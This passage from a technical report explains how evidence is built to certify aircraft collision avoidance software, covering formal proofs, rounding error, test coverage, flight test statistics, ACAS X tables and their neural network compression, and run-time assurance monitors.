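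Fewer than 0.1% of the steps disagreed. Each encounter was run twice, once for conflict bands and once with recovery bands, giving about 34,000 steps, so at most about 34 disagreed. This is good test evidence, but it doesn't extend the proof to the code. A developer would have to explain each disagreement, and the tests would miss any error that appears only outside the 95 encounters. NASA publishes the proofs and the code, so an applicant can repeat the comparison on encounters from its own operation.

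### What floating-point arithmetic adds

The PVS proofs use exact real numbers, but a computer rounds. The rounding error is usually negligible, but near a threshold it can make the program take the wrong branch. In LLR-2 of the model chain for threat ranking, an aircraft that is moving away gets *T* = 0 if its squared distance *q* is at most 4,840,000 (the square of 2,200) and *T* = 600 otherwise. Representable single-precision numbers of that size are 0.5 apart, so a true value of 4,840,000.2 becomes 4,840,000, and the software returns 0 seconds instead of 600. The error is on the cautious side, but it exceeds LLR-2's tolerance of 0.01 seconds, so the requirement needs an exception at that boundary.

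*A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts* (Bernardes Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues) addresses rounding error in the part of DAIDALUS that defines and predicts a loss of well clear. It uses PRECiSA, a tool that turns a PVS definition into C code and calculates a guaranteed limit on the rounding error. The formula for modified tau depends on whether the aircraft are converging, which in exact arithmetic means that **s**·**v** is negative. With an error limit of ε, the generated code treats the aircraft as converging if the computed value is below −ε and as not converging if it is at least ε. Between those values, rounding could have changed the answer, so the function returns a warning.

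PRECiSA couldn't handle the whole definition at once, so the team divided it into six cases, according to whether the relative motion was upwards, downwards or level and whether it had a horizontal component. They proved in PVS that the six cases together matched the original definition. They also proved that the code never overflows and that it flags every case in which rounding could change which branch the code takes. Some of these warnings are false because the error limits are conservative.

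In the published example, positions and speeds lie between 1 and 2, which gives an ε of 3.55 × 10⁻¹⁵. An applicant would have to recalculate ε for real ranges and units. The warning also needs its own requirement. The cautious response would be to treat the aircraft as a threat. Since this behaviour isn't in the original algorithm, it would be a derived requirement for the safety assessors to review.

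*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) uses the well-clear check as a monitor, written in the Copilot language. A monitor checks a property while the system runs, so it can catch violations that occur when traffic doesn't behave as a proof assumed, though it still depends on the tracks it receives.

### Where DO-333 lets proof replace tests

DO-333 lets a developer use proof for objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption. If nobody independently checks a tool's output, the developer must also qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that use.

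A proof about an algorithm can support the objective that the algorithm is accurate, but a proof can replace tests of the program only if it covers the program itself. If it covers the source code, the developer must also show that the compiler preserved the proved property. Structural coverage no longer measures how thorough the verification is when proof replaces tests, so the developer has to show in other ways that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended behaviour.

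By these criteria, the PVS proofs could help show that the DAIDALUS algorithms are accurate, but they couldn't replace tests of the Java or C++ code. With evidence about the compiler, the proofs about the generated C code could replace many tests of the well-clear calculation. Timing, memory and interfaces would still need testing, because DO-333 requires tests on the target computer.

### Tests and structural coverage

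Testers derive tests from the requirements, and structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

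DAIDALUS's horizontal well-clear check has three conditions, if the limits on modified tau count as one:

```
if near or (passes_close and soon): violation = true
```

Here `near` means that the intruder is within 4,000 feet, `passes_close` that its predicted miss distance is at most 4,000 feet, and `soon` that modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Intruder | `near` | `passes_close` | `soon` | Violation |
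|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 ft away, head-on at 600 ft/s | False | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | 12,000 ft away at 600 ft/s, due to pass 6,000 ft away | False | False | True | No |
| 3 | 40,000 ft away, head-on at 600 ft/s | False | True | False | No |
| 4 | 3,000 ft away, moving directly away | True | True | False | Yes |

Test 1 is enough to execute the statement. Tests 1 and 3 give decision coverage, but `near` is false in both, so they would still pass if the programmer had left out `near`. The software would then ignore an aircraft 3,000 feet away that was moving away but might turn back. Test 4 catches the omission. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `passes_close`, tests 1 and 3 only in `soon`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `near`, and the outcome changes in each pair.

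MC/DC can also expose a redundant condition. DAIDALUS gives modified tau a negative value inside the protected distance, which makes test 4 possible. Chen and colleagues use a definition that makes modified tau zero there, so `soon` is true whenever `near` is. `passes_close` is also true whenever `near` is, because the predicted miss distance can't exceed the current distance. Under this definition, no test can show that `near` independently affects the result, so the developer has to remove it or justify keeping it.

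When tests leave code unexecuted, the developer has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, the code may be unreachable, or it may belong to an option that this aircraft doesn't use. Adding a test just to raise the coverage percentage hides the cause.

Full coverage doesn't show that a requirement is right. If someone typed 400 feet instead of 4,000 in a requirement, the programmer would code 400, the tester would calculate expected results from 400, and every test could pass with complete MC/DC. Coverage also can't reveal a missing requirement, because nobody has written the code for it. Other code metrics can't show that requirements are right either. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, most source files scored very well for maintainability and testability, but those scores measure only how the code is written.

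### Bench tests and flight tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real flight computer runs the final software while a simulator sends it sensor messages in real time. Testers can use this setup to check deadlines, such as the 20 milliseconds allowed for ranking 35 threats, and to cause failures that would be dangerous in flight. For example, F3442 requires time stamps based on satellite navigation to survive a loss of signal. A tester can cut the simulated signal during an encounter and check that the tracker still matches old and new detections correctly. F3442 also requires the system to keep reporting a loss of function until it is fully restored, which a tester can check by disconnecting and reconnecting a sensor.

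A bench test is only as varied as its messages, which is why Reliable Robotics' laboratory tests missed the gap in the airport mode.

Flight tests suit detection requirements because every pass gives a result. Suppose the system must have a track on 95% of aircraft by the required range. If 59 independent passes all succeed, the tester can claim this with 95% confidence, since a system that only just fell short would succeed 59 times in a row less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If one pass fails, the tester needs 93 passes in total. These numbers apply to each combination of aircraft type, bearing and background that the applicant claims separately.

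The same arithmetic shows that a flight campaign can establish little about NMACs. Reliable Robotics recorded appropriate guidance in 21 of 31 encounters, a rate with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 81%. NASA and Sikorsky had no NMAC in their helicopter tests, but even if all 33 planned encounters had been completed without one, the true NMAC rate in such encounters could still have been almost 9%.

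Flight tests contribute to the risk ratio mainly by checking the simulation. F3442 requires applicants to support simulation with a sample of physical test data. *Small UAS Detect and Avoid Requirements* (Askelson and Cathey, 2017) compares radio range predictions from a simple mathematical model and an online tool with flight data. An applicant can check an avoidance simulation in the same way by recording sensor errors and response times in flight, putting them into the simulation and replaying the encounters. If the simulated and actual miss distances disagree, the applicant should correct the models before relying on further simulated encounters. Reliable Robotics' prototype had range errors that reached thousands of feet, so a simulation using the standard's error of 50 feet plus a bias would have given a far better risk ratio than the equipment could achieve.

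### Evidence for each requirement

| Requirement | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range, field of regard and share of traffic tracked | Flight tests against real aircraft, reported by type and bearing | Aircraft types and weather not flown |
| Track accuracy and coasting | Flight recordings compared with the aircraft's true positions | Rare sensor errors |
| Formulas for well clear and threat ranking | Proof for all inputs, then boundary tests of the code | Whether the thresholds are right |
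| A manoeuvre that avoids all tracked aircraft | Proof for straight-flying traffic, simulation for aircraft that turn | Encounters that the model lacks |
| NMAC and loss-of-well-clear ratios | Simulated encounters, with confidence intervals and separate induced figures | Errors in the encounter, sensor and pilot models |
| Hourly rate of induced NMACs | Simulation multiplied by a measured encounter rate | Changes in traffic |
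| Processing deadlines, overload and lost data | Hardware-in-the-loop tests on the flight computer | Combinations of faults not tried |
| LLRs | Requirements-based tests, with the coverage that the assurance level demands | Missing or mistaken requirements |
| Rates of lost function and misleading information | Fault trees with hardware failure data, and the assurance level for software | Common causes that the analysts missed |
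| Automatic manoeuvres | Bench tests, then flights with a safety pilot on board | Rare failures |

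## Specifying logic held in computed tables or neural networks

People wrote the rules in DAIDALUS, so a reviewer can look for the requirement behind a line of code. ACAS X instead chooses its advisories from a precomputed table of scores. If it advises a climb 24 seconds before closest approach but not at 26 seconds, the difference comes from millions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and no requirement explains it. Neural networks are even harder to trace because their behaviour depends on weights set by training.

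### How ACAS X scores its advisories

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the version of ACAS X for airliners, which advises only climbs and descents. The system's designers began with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state of an encounter, given the current state and the advisory. A state combines quantities such as the aircraft's vertical speeds and the difference in their heights.

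The designers then put a price on each outcome. An NMAC has a large negative score, and an advisory has a small one because it disrupts the flight. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the encounter and gives each advisory $a$ in each state $s$ a total score:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate score, $P$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and the last term assumes the system makes the best choice from there on.

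Suppose, using invented numbers, that an NMAC scores −1 and an advisory scores −0.01. In some state, staying silent leads to an NMAC 4% of the time, and advising a climb does so 0.5% of the time. Silence then scores −0.04 and the climb −0.015, so the system advises the climb. If the designers changed the advisory's score to −0.05, the climb would score −0.055 and the system would stay silent. This one change would move the alerting boundary throughout the table.

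The aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so the software interpolates between the surrounding ones. If silence scores worse than a climb by 0.025 at one point and better by 0.010 at the next, the advice changes 71% of the way from the first point to the second. No table entry contains that boundary. The software may then adjust the scores for nearby ground or for coordination with another aircraft's equipment. People wrote those adjustments as ordinary rules, so developers can trace them in the usual way.

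### Which part is the low-level requirement

A table entry is detailed enough to code, which is the usual test of an LLR, but nobody can judge whether it satisfies its parent requirement. The version that Jeannin and colleagues studied combines two tables, and the larger has 38,053,125 points. A reviewer who spent one second on each point would need 440 days without a break. A reviewer can judge the penalty assigned to an advisory, but a programmer can't code the look-up from it.

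DO-178C lets a developer divide the problem by treating the table as a *parameter data item*, a file that influences the software's behaviour without changing the executable code and has its own version control. The look-up code then has normal LLRs, such as the order of the dimensions, the interpolation formula and the response to a state outside the grid. The developer has to show through testing that this code handles any file with the specified structure and rejects a damaged one, and separately show that the file itself is correct and complete.

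For an applicant who implements ACAS Xu, a correct table is one identical to the published table, which a file comparison can establish. The standard's test vectors, which pair recorded inputs with expected outputs, then check the look-up code and the adjustments together. The evidence that the advice is good comes from the risk-ratio simulations behind the standard, not from either check, so the table traces to the standard and the committee's reasons for adopting it.

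An applicant who changes the penalties or the aircraft model loses that support. The new values are derived requirements, and the safety assessors need to see them along with new simulations. The developer must also either qualify the program that computes the table or check its output. A second, much simpler program could check each entry by substituting it into the equation above and confirming that both sides agree.

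The trace links should include the model's assumptions about the aircraft. A table computed for an ownship that can climb at 1,500 feet per minute is wrong for one that can climb at only 500, but the file would still match the published copy and pass every test vector.

### Proved safe regions and the entries outside them

Jeannin and colleagues looked for table entries whose advice could lead to an NMAC. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always prevents an NMAC. They proved this property of the regions in KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about continuous motion. They then compared the regions with the advice at the table's grid points.

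The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and that the pilot responds within five seconds by accelerating vertically at a quarter of gravity or more. Before responding, the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction at up to a third of gravity.

These assumptions largely determine the size of the region. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same height, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The ownship gains the necessary 100 feet in 5.6 seconds if it responds immediately, but needs 29.7 seconds if it first spends five seconds in the worst permitted behaviour.

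The comparison identified provably safe parts of the table and counterexamples in which following the advice could lead to an NMAC. The team passed both to the developers of ACAS X. The table was a development version, run 13, so the counterexamples are not evidence about the table in service today.

An entry can fall outside the safe region without being a mistake. The first set of regions accepted an advisory only if it would remain safe for ever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. In the longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted advisories that a later one could correct. They report that this exposed more relevant unexpected behaviour, particularly in advisories that only tell the pilot what not to do. In some states, the aircraft are already too close for any advisory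 to help.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible move, and proves that the ownship always has an escape if it starts in a safe region. The proof adds an assumption that limits the intruder's acceleration relative to the ownship's. No such guarantee is possible against a more agile aircraft that keeps making the wrong move.

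*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and it derives the formula for a safe region automatically from the ownship's path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the ACAS X proof, transferring it from the form that is easier to prove to the form that is easier to compare with a table. During maintenance, a developer who recomputes the table can rerun the comparison without starting a new proof.

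### Compressing the table into neural networks

The ACAS Xu table is too large for many flight computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early version took more than 2 GB even after its designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) reports that the resulting 45 networks occupy 2.4 MB, which is more than 800 times smaller than the table.

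Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each turn advisory (including "clear of conflict", which means no action). The system selects the advisory with the lowest output. Each of these neurons outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The network is therefore linear for any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

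In 2017, the verification tool Reluplex made such networks checkable by splitting the problem into cases only where necessary. It was tested on ten properties, each stating what the network must or must not advise within a range of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses them. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, making 186 problems. The original Reluplex runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 organisers allowed 116 seconds per problem.

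A yes-or-no answer is of limited use when a network violates a property, as many of these networks do with the second property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of a violation. A safety assessor could use these limits if the assumed distribution of encounters is realistic. The definition of the property also needs checking. In Reluplex's version, a network fails if "clear of conflict" gets the *worst* score against a distant, much slower intruder, whereas the 2026 paper describes failure as "clear of conflict" getting the *best* score.

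All ten properties concern a single decision, but a collision develops over many. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the loop in which the network advises, the aircraft moves and the network advises again. They divided the states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find earlier states that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flew straight, and still found the system unsafe. Because real conditions are harder than these, better sensors or faster pilots would not fix the problem. The finding applies to networks trained on an early prototype, not to the table in the published standard.

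### Networks with a table of corrections

The "Safety Net" design by Christensen and colleagues compares the network with the original table at every grid point and stores the table's advisory in a list wherever the two differ. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the state isn't there. The combination therefore matches the table at every grid point.

They tested it on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Networks with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons matched at least 97% of the data. Including the corrections, the neural network version was almost 1,000 times smaller than the HCAS table and more than ten times smaller than the VCAS table.

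This restores a trace link, because the network now has a parent that specifies its output exactly. But the claimed "100% correct" covers only the grid points. Between them, the developer has to round the state to a grid point or prove agreement over the whole cell. An earlier study of the same idea did prove agreement over cells, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft already at the same altitude or about to be. "Correct" also means only that the network matches the table, so the Safety Net would reproduce any unsafe entries like those Jeannin and colleagues found. The remaining difficulty is scale, since HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second and the full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified ones.

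### Requirements for a learned vision sensor

A network that finds aircraft in camera images has no table to match, and nobody can write down which pixel patterns show an aircraft. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that breaking down requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour. It expects evidence about the data, the learning process and performance within a declared operational domain (the conditions in which the system may operate).

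Take the 20 kg delivery drone, which needs to detect a 120-knot light aircraft at 1.72 nautical miles. An aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is then 0.2 degrees wide, or between six and seven pixels if each pixel covers 0.03 degrees. Thousands of sharp photographs of aircraft at close range would therefore do little to support the requirement. These are illustrative requirements to replace the LLRs:

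| Subject | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Operational domain | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, and no detection credit within 10 degrees of the sun |
| Training data | Aircraft 4 to 20 pixels wide, including gliders, helicopters and crop dusters, against sky, fields and buildings |
| Test data | No flight, aircraft or location that also appears in the training data |
| Labels | True position from a recorder on the intruder, not from a person looking at the image |
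| Missed aircraft | A track by 1.72 miles in at least 95% of encounters, for every combination of type, background and light |
| False detections | At most one false track in 10 flight hours |
| Leaving the domain | Report a loss of function within one second |

The sun exclusion in the first row leaves a gap in the field of regard. An intruder can approach from that direction, so the safety assessors have to decide whether another sensor must cover it. The last row is harder to meet than it looks, because the software needs a way to measure visibility that doesn't depend on the network.

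Four aircraft types, three backgrounds and three kinds of light make 36 combinations. Each needs 59 encounters without a miss to support the 95% figure, so testers need 2,124 encounters in all. A 20-second pass filmed at ten images per second gives 200 images but counts as one encounter, because the aircraft, background and light hardly change. Testers need to count false detections per hour instead. The same camera takes 36,000 images an hour, so a network that falsely detects an aircraft in one image out of 10,000 does so 3.6 times an hour, and the tracker has to reject nearly all of these detections.

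### Standards and rules still in draft

The main standard for this kind of evidence will be ARP6983, which SAE and EUROCAE are writing together. It is known in Europe as ED-324, and some papers call it AS6983. An August 2025 committee briefing, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases should follow by mid-2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error. A developer who trains avoidance logic that way therefore can't expect the first edition to cover it fully.

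EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a second proposal will apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. A learned system that manoeuvres without a pilot would probably fall under EASA's Level 3, advanced automation. The agency first addressed that level in a draft concept paper in June and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

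The FAA is less specific. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the agency's 2024 roadmap acknowledges that aviation lacks a method for assuring AI. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the roadmap sets no dates. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a federal report on research that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

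An applicant with a learned component therefore has to negotiate the evidence case by case. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted machine learning, such as a runway sign classifier, into conventional processes up to level C, but they consider standard verification insufficient at the stricter levels that a collision avoidance function may need.

### A monitor that can take over

*Run-time assurance*, described in ASTM's standard practice F3269, avoids much of this difficulty by limiting what the untraceable component can do. A complex function, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is within safe limits, and a switch hands control to a simple recovery function if it isn't. The developer writes full requirements, trace links and tests for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

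The hard part is deciding when the monitor should switch from the network to the recovery manoeuvre. Jeannin and colleagues' rule for "clear of conflict" is a good model. Under that rule, issuing no advisory is safe only if some advisory will still be safe one second later. Similarly, a monitor should let the network keep control for another second only if the recovery manoeuvre will still work afterwards, whatever the network does in that second.

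Suppose that the recovery manoeuvre is a climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the intruder flies level, and the monitor runs once a second. Let $z$ be the ownship's height above the intruder in feet and $w$ its vertical speed in feet per second. $T$ is the time in seconds until the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally. In the worst case, the network accelerates the aircraft downwards at $A = 10.7$ ft/s² (a third of gravity) for one second, after which the climb begins at $a = 8.04$ ft/s² (a quarter). The height difference when the intruder arrives is then

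$$z_T = z + w - \frac{A}{2} + \frac{25^2 - (w-A)^2}{2a} + 25\,(T - 1 - t_a), \qquad t_a = \frac{25 - (w - A)}{a}$$

The monitor takes over if $z_T$ is 100 feet or less, or if $T$ is less than $1 + t_a$, when the ownship would not yet have reached its full climb rate. For two aircraft in level flight at the same height, closing at 450 knots, the results are:

| $T$ | Distance | $z_T$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
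| 10 s | 8,095 ft | 140 ft | The network keeps control |
| 9 s | 7,336 ft | 115 ft | The network keeps control |
| 8 s | 6,576 ft | 90 ft | The monitor starts the climb |

The switch comes at 8.4 seconds. Even if the network behaves as badly as possible after the check at 9 seconds, the climb still achieves 115 feet. Each check therefore guarantees that the climb will still be available at the next one, and this guarantee does not depend on how the network works.

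The switching time depends on the inputs. Every 25 feet of possible height error adds a second, so a 100-foot allowance moves the switch to 12.4 seconds. An aircraft that climbs at only 500 feet per minute would have to switch at 16.4 seconds even with perfect data.

### Whether the monitor has to solve the avoidance problem itself

With one intruder, there is still good reason to keep the network, even though this monitor already tracks the intruder, predicts its path and has a manoeuvre ready. The network handles the earlier part of the encounter, when a slight turn is enough. The monitor only has to check one fixed manoeuvre, and need not find the best one, follow the right-of-way rules or keep nuisance alerts low. Its calculation takes a few lines of code, which a tester can check at every boundary.

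More traffic strengthens the objection. If another aircraft is 300 feet above, the climb is no longer safe, so the monitor also needs a descent and one or two turns. With four recovery manoeuvres and 35 tracks, it makes 140 checks a second, which a simple loop can still do. But the monitor must always have at least one manoeuvre that is safe against every aircraft and the ground. In dense traffic, the only escape may be a sequence, such as a turn followed by a climb, and the monitor would have to search for it.

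*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, gives a strong example of this approach. Its controller picks from a dictionary of action sequences and, under the assumptions of its model, guarantees that it can remain safe indefinitely. A developer with such a controller needs the network only for comfort and efficiency.

Uncertainty about the intruder's movements also makes a simple monitor take over unnecessarily often. The calculation above assumes a constant closing speed. To allow for any turn by either aircraft, the monitor would always have to assume the highest possible closing speed. It would then order a climb whenever another aircraft was at the same height within 1.13 nautical miles, even if that aircraft was flying away. A more selective monitor needs better predictions, and each refinement makes it more like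 the software it checks. Developers should therefore measure how often the monitor takes over in simulated encounters. If it takes over in most of them, the recovery function is the actual avoidance system, and the safety assessment should use its risk ratio.

A monitor of this kind can't compensate for a learned sensor that misses an aircraft if both rely on the same camera. Like the monitor that would justify level B, it needs a separate source of tracks, such as a radar.
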